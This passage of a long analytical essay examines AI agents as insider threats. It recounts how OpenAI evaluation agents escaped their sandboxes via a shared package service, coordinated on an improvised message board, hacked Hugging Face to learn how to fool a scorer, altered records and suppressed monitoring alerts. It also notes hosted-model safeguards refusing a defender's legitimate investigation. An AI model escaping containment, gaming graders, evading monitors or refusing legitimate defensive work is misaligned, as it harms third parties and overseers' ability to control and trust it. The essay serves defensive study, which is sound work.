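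Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software. It is allowed to read a folder of customer records, because some of its tests use them, but not to write to a storage area that the company shares with outside contractors. The logs show that it has copied 4,000 records there, which was possible only because someone had set a permission wrongly. The logs could look the same whether the agent was making a backup before a risky change and chose the wrong place, or was pursuing an aim that its developers never gave it.

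### Four ways to classify the copied files

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks. It groups misaligned objectives with software bugs and specification errors, as failures without malice. By these definitions, the incident is a safety failure whichever explanation is true, because only people's intentions count and nobody inside or outside the company meant the records to end up in the shared storage. If an outsider had tricked the agent into copying them, it would be a security failure.

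They keep the two apart because each needs its own tools. A checksum reveals when noise has garbled a message, but an eavesdropper who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. This is a good reason to separate noise from eavesdroppers, but it weakens the case for classing every misaligned model as a safety problem. A model that plans its steps and can respond to a safeguard resembles the eavesdropper more than the noise, even if nobody intended it to behave that way. If problems should be classified by the tools they need, at least some misaligned models belong under security.

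Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, focus on access instead. In their summary, insider risk requires only that someone or something with authorised access takes actions that can do damage, deliberately or not. The agent's copying is therefore insider risk on both explanations. The motive affects only whether it is called a "leak" (deliberate) or a "spill" (accidental) in US government usage.

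They wrote for the US government, which now runs AI models on classified networks and whose military AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had more than 1.3 million users. They argue that models may pose a greater risk than staff, because insider-threat programmes for staff don't clearly cover models. They are probably right about the gap. But they also call the two kinds of insider risk "functionally indistinguishable", which goes too far, if only because a model, unlike an employee, can be copied a thousand times. In Google DeepMind's plan, *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) likewise treat AI control as close to insider-threat prevention.

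The IEC's 2019 guide takes an older definition from a security specification published in 2009. It defines an inside attack as one by an "entity" that has permission to use a system but uses it in a way that whoever gave the permission did not approve. Since the definition refers to an entity and not a person, it can cover an AI agent as written. But the same entry limits attacks to deliberate attempts to evade security and violate a system's security policy, so the misplaced backup isn't an attack. Copying the records for the agent's own purposes would be one if a model can act deliberately, but people dispute whether it can.

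Some of the disagreement comes from the words "safety" and "security". Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, compared their use across power grids, nuclear plants and telecommunications networks, found inconsistencies and overlaps, and offered a framework intended to expose such differences. SEMA stands for "System vs. Environment" and "Malicious vs. Accidental" (Paul, 2016, *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering*). An analyst asks whether anyone meant harm and whether the risk comes from the system or its surroundings. In Li and Hankin's summary, safety concerns accidents that may damage the environment, while security concerns malicious attacks that may harm the system, the environment or both. Later work split the two into six narrower concepts, including robustness, self-protection and containment ability.

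The question about the source is awkward for an AI agent because the answer depends on where the analyst draws the edge of the system. To the team that runs the agent, the agent is the system, and it has harmed something outside. To the team that runs the shared storage, the agent is part of the environment, and it has harmed the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer Chinese terms, reports Bloomfield and Rushby's rule that safety is about systems harming their environment and security is about the environment harming systems. By this rule, the first team is correct to call the copying a safety failure, and the second is correct to call it a security failure.

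| Scheme | What decides the label | The agent misplaced a backup | The agent had an aim of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Whether a person meant harm | Safety failure | Safety failure |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Authorised access and a damaging act | Insider risk (accidental) | Insider risk (deliberate) |
| IEC | Whether the attempt was deliberate | No attack | Inside attack |
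| Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet | Malice, and the source of the risk | Accidental; source depends on the team | Malicious; source depends on the team |

In the first hours after the discovery, the definition based on access is the most useful. The records are exposed whatever the agent's motive, and someone has to remove them and correct the permission. An investigator who needed to know the motive before choosing a procedure might wait a long time. The motive matters more later, when the company decides whether to reword an instruction or stop trusting the model.

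### How the US government looks for insiders

Calling a model an insider helps only if some of what organisations know about human insiders applies to it. In *Control & Computer Security* (Kelly, 2025), Steve Kelly told Buck Shlegeris, an AI control researcher, how the US government deals with insiders. Kelly is a retired FBI agent who spent most of his career on cyber investigations.

About four million people hold US security clearances. Before someone gets one, investigators look for criminal records and drug problems, and may question neighbours about the candidate's life since age 18. The checks continue after hiring, and employees get access only to the information and buildings their work requires.

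For the most sensitive work, Kelly said, an organisation has to assume that its vetting has failed and that an insider is already present. Some insiders join with hostile aims, while others change later because of money troubles, a failing relationship or growing anger at their employer. An insider threat programme is a small team that searches for these people using data from across the organisation. Without one, the organisation is waiting for something to happen. Kelly would make the team somewhat independent of the security department, much as a company separates its auditors from the managers they check.

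The US government began to require insider-threat programmes in all its agencies after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave classified files to WikiLeaks. It was still carrying out the reforms when Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, caused a much more damaging breach.

It is hard to tell how well any of this works. Kelly thought nobody knew whether the US government was better at it than other countries, and the public mostly hears about cases that end in prosecution. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) calls personnel security immature compared with cyber security and says that many of its practices have little evidence behind them. Paul Martin used to run security for the UK Parliament, and Sarah Mercer researches AI at the Alan Turing Institute. The most skilled insiders may never be found, so organisations tend to underestimate how many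 they have. An AI company that copies these programmes is adopting practices backed by long experience but few measured results.

### Vetting a model

A model has no criminal record, debts or former neighbours for a clearance investigator to look into. Martin and Mercer suggest that its nearest equivalent to a CV is the model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose and test results. They also imagine a body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, keeping records of models' past wrongdoing. These sources would provide much less information than a clearance investigation, but a company can test a model in ways that no employer could test a person.

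Airport security agencies try to get weapons past their own screeners, and companies send their staff fake phishing emails. But investigators would very rarely pick an employee at random and offer them money for secrets. They would normally need reasonable suspicion first, and they would risk entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit an offence they weren't already disposed to commit. Kelly pointed out that, unlike an employee, a model has no constitutional rights. A company can therefore test a model with thousands of invented temptations without first having a reason to suspect it.

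The time spent on testing is also easier to justify for a model than for a human employee. Shlegeris compared a model to an employee who lives for a million years, on whom an employer could reasonably spend a thousand person-years of testing. If a model runs as 10,000 copies, 1,000 hours of testing comes to six minutes per copy.

Like stings on people, these tests can fail because the target may recognise them. Kelly joked that he would be suspicious if attractive women suddenly took an interest in him.

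One round of testing is also not enough. According to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders became active only after joining, and the Germanwings co-pilot had passed a demanding selection years before the crash. A model's behaviour can also change after deployment, when it receives new data or when well-meaning developers edit its instructions. A company should test the model again after such edits, which is much easier than vetting an employee every week.

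### Deterrence and warning signs

An employee caught stealing records can lose their job or go to prison. Martin and Mercer think it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI system meaningfully accountable. The deterrence they discuss for AI insiders is aimed at outsiders who might plant or manipulate a model. A company can withdraw a model that misbehaves, but it would be unwise to rely on the prospect of withdrawal to restrain it.

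This means a company can rely less on a written rule when an AI agent might be misaligned. Most employees wouldn't copy customer records to a forbidden place even if they noticed that the permission allowed it, partly because they might be caught. With such an agent, the company could count only on the permission to prevent the copying, and the permission was set wrongly.

The usual warning signs are missing as well. Colleagues may notice that someone has money problems or has become bitter about work, but an agent has no private life in which such problems could develop. Even with people, specialists still struggle to find reliable predictors. There is also much less time to notice an agent's actions. An employee copying thousands of records by hand might take days, during which a colleague could ask what they were doing, while an agent can finish before anyone arrives at work. A team that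 reads the logs once a week would learn a lot about what happened but too late to prevent it, so more of the defence has to work automatically.

### Many copies of one insider

Numbers matter in a less obvious way. Imagine that one employee in 2,000 would betray the company, and that one model in 2,000 would too. These figures are invented. If a company has 2,000 employees who make up their minds independently, the chance that at least one of them is a bad insider is

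1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.63

If the company instead runs 2,000 copies of one model, the chance that it has any bad insiders is only 0.0005, but if it has any, the whole workforce of 2,000 may be bad. The expected number of bad insiders is one for both companies. The company with human staff will probably have a problem at some point, though one it can survive, while the company with copies will probably have none.

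Many security procedures require a second person's approval, which works well when the two people are independent. In the example, the chance that both would betray the company is

1/2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1 in 4 million

With two copies of one model, the probability stays at 1 in 2,000 if the copies share an aim. The real difference between human colleagues and copies of a model is smaller, because colleagues sometimes conspire and copies with different instructions may behave differently. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from several vendors to check each other's work. This helps for the same reason that diverse safeguards help against an attacker, and it fails in the same way if the models share a weakness.

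Copies also make it harder to act on a suspicion. Shlegeris recalled that the FBI moved Robert Hanssen, who had spied on it for years, to a job without sensitive information before arresting him. If one copy of a model is suspect, so are all the others, and a company can't easily suspend its entire workforce. The closest human equivalent may be learning that a whole department is compromised, which Kelly agreed would be horrible. A company can prepare by deciding which work must continue and arranging for people or a different model to take it over.

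### Access and readable reasoning

Companies use AI partly because it can process more information than their staff can. Martin and Mercer therefore expect AI insiders to have wider access, on average, than human ones. Both kinds of insider can also accumulate permissions over time. When employees change roles, companies often forget to cancel their old access rights, a problem known as privilege creep.

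Strict limits on access are unpleasant for people. Kelly, who summed up the trade-off as "security is one over convenience", went to the office every day of the Covid pandemic because his work required secure systems, and he had to leave his phone outside. An AI agent won't resign or lose morale over such limits, so a company could give it permission to read the customer records for a single test and withdraw the permission afterwards.

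The other great advantage over human insiders is that many models write out their reasoning before they act, while no employer has a similar record of what its staff were thinking. If the agent had written that it needed a backup, the innocent explanation for the copied files would be more likely.

Reading a model's written reasoning would still not give certainty. Martin and Mercer warn that it isn't a literal account of how the model reached its answer, though they add that people's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable too. The advantage of having this reasoning to read is also shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute has reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so. A company that can no longer read an agent's reasoning has to judge it mainly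 by its actions, as it judges its employees.

### The case for assuming the worst

People who work on AI control often design defences as though the model were hostile and good at using its access. This applies Kelly's assumption about organisations to a single model. A company that doesn't know a model's aims is in much the same position as an agency that doesn't know which of its employees is a spy. A clean record proves little in either case, because a careful spy or a misaligned model could have one too.

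Assuming hostility also simplifies the design. A correctly set permission would have kept the records out of the shared storage whether the agent was mistaken or malicious, so the engineer who set it wouldn't have needed to know the agent's motives. Protection against a determined opponent will often stop accidents too, but a safeguard designed for accidents, such as the checksum, may not stop an opponent. Trusting a hostile model could also cause damage that a company can't undo, while distrusting a harmless one only wastes time and money.

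The assumption needs limits, because no defence works against an opponent who can do anything. Nuclear regulators set such limits in the design basis threat, which takes the attackers' hostility for granted but specifies their numbers and weapons. An AI company can similarly assume the worst about a model's aims while estimating its abilities from tests. It should leave a margin for error, since the model may be able to do more than it did in the tests.

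### What it costs

Investigating every odd event as a possible betrayal takes a lot of work. If a company's monitors flag 1,000 events a month and a full insider investigation takes four hours, investigating them all would take 4,000 hours, or about 25 full-time staff. A ten-minute check of each event for ordinary faults would take 167 hours, or about one full-time employee. The company could give every event the short check and fully investigate only the 50 that involved sensitive data, which would take 367 hours, or between two and three staff. This would miss a hostile act that looked trivial, but few companies would pay for the 22 extra staff needed to investigate everything.

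Kelly noted that taxpayers pay to protect national security information, while a start-up may have no money for a security programme. Competition makes this worse, since a company that slows down its agents can lose business to one that doesn't.

Preparing for betrayal can also draw attention away from accidents, which are more common. Most of what Google DeepMind's monitoring flagged involved no adversarial intent, and Kelly likewise said that people who commit minor security violations are mostly taking shortcuts to get their work done. A warning that contractors could read anything in the shared storage would probably have stopped an agent that had chosen the wrong place by mistake, but a hostile agent would have ignored it. A team that rates each defence by how well it works against a hostile model would therefore give the warning no credit, even though it takes almost no effort to add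 and might prevent most of these incidents.

Reducing accidents should also make hostile models easier to detect. Shlegeris suggested to Kelly that when employees constantly push against restrictions to get their work done, the malicious ones are harder to identify. If the company's agents rarely put files in the wrong place by mistake, an investigator has more reason to take the next case seriously.

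### Mistaking a fault for an intention

Martin and Mercer warn that apparently calculated deceit may be an unintended result of ambiguous instructions or patterns in the training data. In one experiment they discuss, a model received an inside tip about a share, traded on it despite being told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the reason from its manager. In their view, the model had the goal of making money, and it may not have been obvious to the model that management's wishes came first. This explains the trade better than it does the concealment, which is hard to attribute to a misunderstanding.

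Still, their warning applies to anyone who investigates on the assumption that the agent is hostile. If a clean record can be a sign of concealment and a mistake can be a cover story, no evidence could clear a model. The assumption is a sound basis for designing defences, but an investigator who starts from it has presumed what the investigation is supposed to establish. It also shouldn't be used to estimate how many models are hostile.

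In June 2017, engineers at the Saudi refinery looked for a fault and missed an attack. An AI company that looks only for an attack could make the opposite mistake. It might conclude that the agent had stolen the customer records, withdraw the model and consider the threat dealt with. But if nobody corrected the permission, even an aligned replacement could put the records back in the shared storage the next time it needed a backup.

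## OpenAI's evaluation agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI staff discovered that AI agents under test had taken over one of the company's internal services. They repaired the service and restarted the tests. Four days later, the agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's responders had fixed the flaw but done nothing about the agents that had used it. This is nearly the reverse of withdrawing a suspect model but leaving a wrong permission in place.

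### Warnings in May and June

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without a direct internet connection. It installed software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own machines.

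The problem began in May, during unrelated training runs. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. This required no hacking because OpenAI had given all the agents the same login. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the service. Around that time, an internal team noticed message board activity and some of the forbidden internet access.

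On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run "was not required".

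The advice probably seemed reasonable because a hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking. But the agents' instructions plainly did not allow them to take over a package service. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI control, reviewed the incident at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the instructions let each agent use only one specified flaw in its target program.

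### The repair and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt version running. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog. The tests resumed on 7 July.

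OpenAI responded more carefully than the refinery did after its first shutdown, because OpenAI's responders kept the evidence and knew there had been a compromise. However, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or its significance before the restart. Their own responders had seen it on 27 June, and another team had seen it in May.

The repair lasted less than two days. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the first agents in Wijk and colleagues' dataset started running. Later that day they had a new message board.

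### The intrusion, seen from both companies

By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the new board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems and used login credentials that its users had accidentally left on public web pages. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

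The agents did less damage than this access would have allowed. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Both companies had thought the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

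Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving access rights. By then agents had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI shut down the evaluation and disclosed the incident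 publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came at weekends, and most of the intrusion also happened at a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Switching safeguards off to measure danger

OpenAI normally runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, alongside its models. For ExploitGym, it switched the classifiers off and ran the models in a form less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It had to remove these safeguards to find out what the models could do for someone who had got past them, because the score would otherwise have measured the models and the safeguards together.

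That conflict is real, but OpenAI had left out more safeguards than the measurement required. Blocking an agent's attacks lowers its score, but OpenAI could have read the agent's written reasoning from outside the sandbox without lowering it. OpenAI already monitored reasoning this way, mostly for agents that wrote code inside the company and much less for research runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

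OpenAI made this estimate after studying what the agents had done, so it already knew what its monitors should look for. An earlier warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion.

### One service for every agent

OpenAI introduced Artifactory partly as a security measure. Agents need software packages to do useful work, and Artifactory let them fetch packages through an internal service, so the sandboxes never had to contact the public internet directly. It also made the research more reliable, so it began as a synergy, in the terms used for the office door.

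But the service could reach the internet, and every sandbox could reach the service. When one agent tried to connect to the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent went through Artifactory instead. The shared service also connected agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. It was a potential source of common-cause failure, since a single flaw in it could undo the isolation of thousands of sandboxes at once.

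After 20 July OpenAI removed Artifactory from the sandboxes and at first blocked all their outbound connections. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". Its longer-term design lets high-risk runs use only a store of cached internet content, and only for work that needs it. This is a sensible compromise, but the store is another shared service and will need the same scrutiny as Artifactory.

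### Refusals that blocked the investigation

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first sent them to leading models hosted by other companies, but those companies' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the requests contained large amounts of real attack material, and that the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run on their own computers. With it, Hugging Face did in hours what it said would normally take days.

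The attacking agents were running without classifiers, so the safeguards on hosted models hindered only the defenders in this incident, although they may have prevented other attacks that nobody heard about. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against such safeguards.

The provider of a hosted model has much the same problem as the designers of the cockpit lock, because people who need opposite responses send it the same input. Unlike the lock, the provider can check beforehand who its customers are. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) quotes Diana Kelley of Noma Security as saying that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the restrictions. OpenAI did have a trusted-access programme for defenders, but it added Hugging Face only after the attack. Wijk and colleagues also ran into OpenAI's classifiers when they began analysing the agents'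 records, and OpenAI was able to quickly give them access to a model without classifiers because it knew who they were.

An intruder can steal verified access. The agents collected credentials for several of Hugging Face's internal systems, and if such credentials include a trusted account, the intruder gets a model with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face advises companies to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own computers before an incident, which avoids this problem and keeps stolen data in-house. But this costs money, and many smaller companies will not prepare for an attack they don't expect.

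### Measures that served both purposes

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion using a language model that sorted its security alerts, separating likely attacks from everyday noise. Connections between several signals revealed the compromise. Such a system can detect an attack without determining whether it comes from a criminal, a faulty program or somebody else's misaligned agent. Hugging Face could therefore contain the agents three days before it published anything and a week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

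The outage on 4 July, an ordinary reliability problem, helped OpenAI by leading responders to the administrator-level compromise, much as the refinery's second shutdown exposed the malware. Agents that used the service more sparingly might have stayed hidden longer.

The agents' written reasoning was useful for both alignment research and security, and for now it is better evidence than the records of their actions. They wrote quite openly about their plans to deceive the scorer, even while they looked for ways to falsify those records. OpenAI reported that none of the falsification it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless found altered outputs in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the monitors may use different records, but a company that assumes its logs are complete would want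 to check whether the monitors' logs were altered too.

### Separate lessons for security and alignment

OpenAI's report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, because the incident raises the questions of how the agents could get out and why they tried, which have different remedies.

For security, OpenAI treats the agents much like skilled human attackers who never tire and share everything they learn. It concludes that companies should assume a model can find unknown flaws, that no single control is fully reliable, and that companies need several independent controls, including some that protect the other controls. The same advice would apply if criminals had been running the agents, and OpenAI expects some criminals to run such agents soon.

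In the alignment chapter, OpenAI looks for causes in training and finds that it had sometimes rewarded the behaviour it later had to contain. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program it wasn't allowed to see. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post using an interface with no such option. It took control of its environment, changed the time and also received a reward. Training of this kind teaches a model to look for other tools when the permitted ones don't work.

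Impossible tasks made this worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks were about 47 times as likely to come up there as the others:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had also trained the main model involved to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents, which is useful when an agent has a feasible task and permission to collaborate. A firewall can't correct these tendencies, and any gap in it would remain even if the test contained no impossible tasks.

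The company's plan has four parts:

| Part of the plan | Which lessons it draws on | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harden research systems | Security | Separate layers of network isolation; regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own defences |
| Monitor written reasoning | Both | Monitoring of training and tests; alerts to security and research staff at any hour |
| Improve alignment | Alignment | Training against cheating and unauthorised access; alignment tests for internal models too |
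| Centralise incident response | Both | Agreed triggers for escalation; clearer authority to pause a run |

The two shared parts most directly address what went wrong on 27 June. Under the new monitoring rules, staff who receive a serious alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false are expected to pause the activity. This makes stopping the default, as it is for a safety controller. The rule alone would not have been enough in June, because the responders understood what they were seeing and still thought it acceptable. The escalation triggers are meant to address this. They include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

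OpenAI's reason for the fourth part is that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", so the response may need people from both fields. This reason is relevant to the whole comparison with industry.

### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) that customers' versions use. OpenAI also tried its "auto-review" feature, in which a second model checks risky actions, on records from the incident. The feature would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

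If the result holds up, the setting has a large effect on behaviour. The result also suggests a simple precaution, which is to tell the agent to stay within bounds. That needn't make it worse at its task, and a tester could include the instruction even with the classifiers off.

The result doesn't show that the models are safe in production. "Can drop" may describe the best case, and OpenAI's figure is a ratio, which says little without the rate it started from. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 20,000 agents and that each has a 2% chance of trying to break into something. That makes 400 agents. After a hundredfold cut the expected number is four, and the chance that at least one agent tries is

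1 − (1 − 0.0002)^20,000 ≈ 0.98

One willing agent could be enough if it shares what it finds. A single agent found the first Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. But the calculation treats the agents as independent, and most of the 700 joined after others had shown them how. With far fewer willing agents, the message board might never have become useful, so the real benefit could be greater than calculated.

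It is also unclear how far the finding applies to the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI cut off access to that model after the incident and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers couldn't use it either, so the experiments may have involved other models. Also, a model that behaves well because of its instructions may behave badly without them, and OpenAI's testers had left them out.

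### What outsiders could check

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the company's monitoring inadequate and points out that its report omits the prompt it gave the agents. Even allowing for hindsight, OpenAI's staff had more evidence than the refinery's engineers did, since people had seen the message board twice before the restart and knew that agents were responsible for it.

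Wijk and colleagues, the outside reviewers, spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven questions agreed with the company, mostly about the week from 7 to 13 July. The review's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of safeguards, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the planned repairs. The reviewers therefore did not check the hundredfold reduction or the claim that better monitoring would have caught the agents in time. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

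The reviewers acknowledged two further problems. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is roughly a word or part of one), and had to rely on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of the data to see how a model's behaviour changes.

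### California's lawsuit

Schneier, a security expert, asked in August why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. One obstacle to prosecution is that the act's main offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

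On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit concerns the company's precautions and public statements, so the state can largely avoid asking what the agents or anyone else intended. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the suit calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. It is hard to judge how serious the undisclosed incidents were without knowing what counts as losing control. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of having "thwarted"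 its investigation by withholding details. The state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been open about the incident, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. According to the complaint, Boone adds, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations, but this one concerns the monitoring that much of the August plan depends on.

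### Whether either would have been enough

Better security alone could probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had removed Artifactory from the sandboxes on 6 July, as it did two weeks later, the agents would have lost the route they used. Patching the known flaw was much less effective, since the agents found another way out within hours. Removing Artifactory would not have stopped them from cheating or from attacking the systems they could still reach, which included OpenAI's own. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

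Better-behaved models would also have prevented the intrusion, even with every flaw still in place. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those already established on the board joined in. But nearly every one of tens of thousands of agents would have to behave well, including those with days to spend on impossible tasks. Nobody yet knows how to train models to be that reliable, and well-behaved models at OpenAI would not protect Hugging Face from anyone else's models.

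The security and alignment failures also contributed to each other, which is easy to miss when the two are treated as alternatives. The model that led the intrusion had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI found that probing for such openings increased during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that some of this probing had earned rewards. The model thus learned partly from a gap in the sandbox, and then looked for new ones. Closing the first gap in May would have improved both security and the model's behaviour.

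The decision of 27 June might have been the easiest point to intervene, since doing so would have required neither a stronger sandbox nor a better model. But stopping the run would have helped only if someone had asked why the agents were leaving each other messages. OpenAI stopped its tests on 5 July and restarted them two days later without knowing the reason for the messages.

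## Who is responsible for each defence in an AI company

OpenAI's on-call staff let the June test run continue, and the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard about the agents' message board before testing resumed. A company is less likely to repeat this if it decides beforehand who may stop an agent and who needs to be told. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such decisions in public documents and found a good deal about the defences but much less about who is in charge of them.

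The analysis covered a generic company based on the safety frameworks and risk reports of leading AI companies and on laws in California and the EU. Its engineers use an AI coding agent that can change the company's own code. The danger analysed was loss of control, meaning that people can no longer constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

Their three methods come from systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents caused by how parts interact. A fault tree starts from parts that fail, so it can miss an accident in which every part works. The Germanwings cockpit door, for example, worked as designed.

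### What the published rules leave out

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) suits a system that an analyst knows only from documents. It has four steps:

1. Obtain a description of how people intend to run the system.
2. List everyone and everything that can act on it, what each may do, and what information each gets back.
3. Record every blank, without guessing what belongs there.
4. Check the plan against outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and mark each requirement as met, violated or unknown.

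AI companies don't publish a single description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from their sources. It has 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of security infrastructure and six human roles. The researchers listed what these controllers do in a 21-row table and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

Many of the gaps concern quantities, such as whether human reviewers have enough time for all the code that agents produce. The more basic ones concern people. For four actions, the documents name nobody to carry them out:

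- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may use;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, and writing the regular summaries that California requires;
- pausing or restricting a model, or passing its work to a weaker but more trusted model or to people;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The documents also don't specify who writes the rules for four mechanisms that constrain the agent: access controls, a list of commands it may run without approval, automatic tests for changes that would weaken the code's security, and sandboxes. (The access policy is missing an owner in both this list and the previous one.) An engineer might add one website a week for fifty weeks to a sandbox's list of permitted sites, each for a good reason. Reviewers would approve each addition separately, but nobody would be responsible for checking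 whether the agent still needed all fifty.

The researchers also found that an executive-level safety officer can let staff use a model temporarily before a full audit is complete, but that no document gives anyone the matching power to narrow or withdraw that use. However, in another row of their table, the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the gap is probably smaller than this finding suggests. The officer can restrict a model when deciding how far to deploy it, but it is unclear who can withdraw it once people are using it and confidence in it drops.

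The description of incident response has a similar weakness. It lists several things responders can do, including reversing the damage, patching the monitor and changing how the company trains its models, but it doesn't mention pausing the model. The list may be incomplete, but someone reading it during an incident could reasonably conclude that pausing was somebody else's decision.

### Safeguards that no longer match the model

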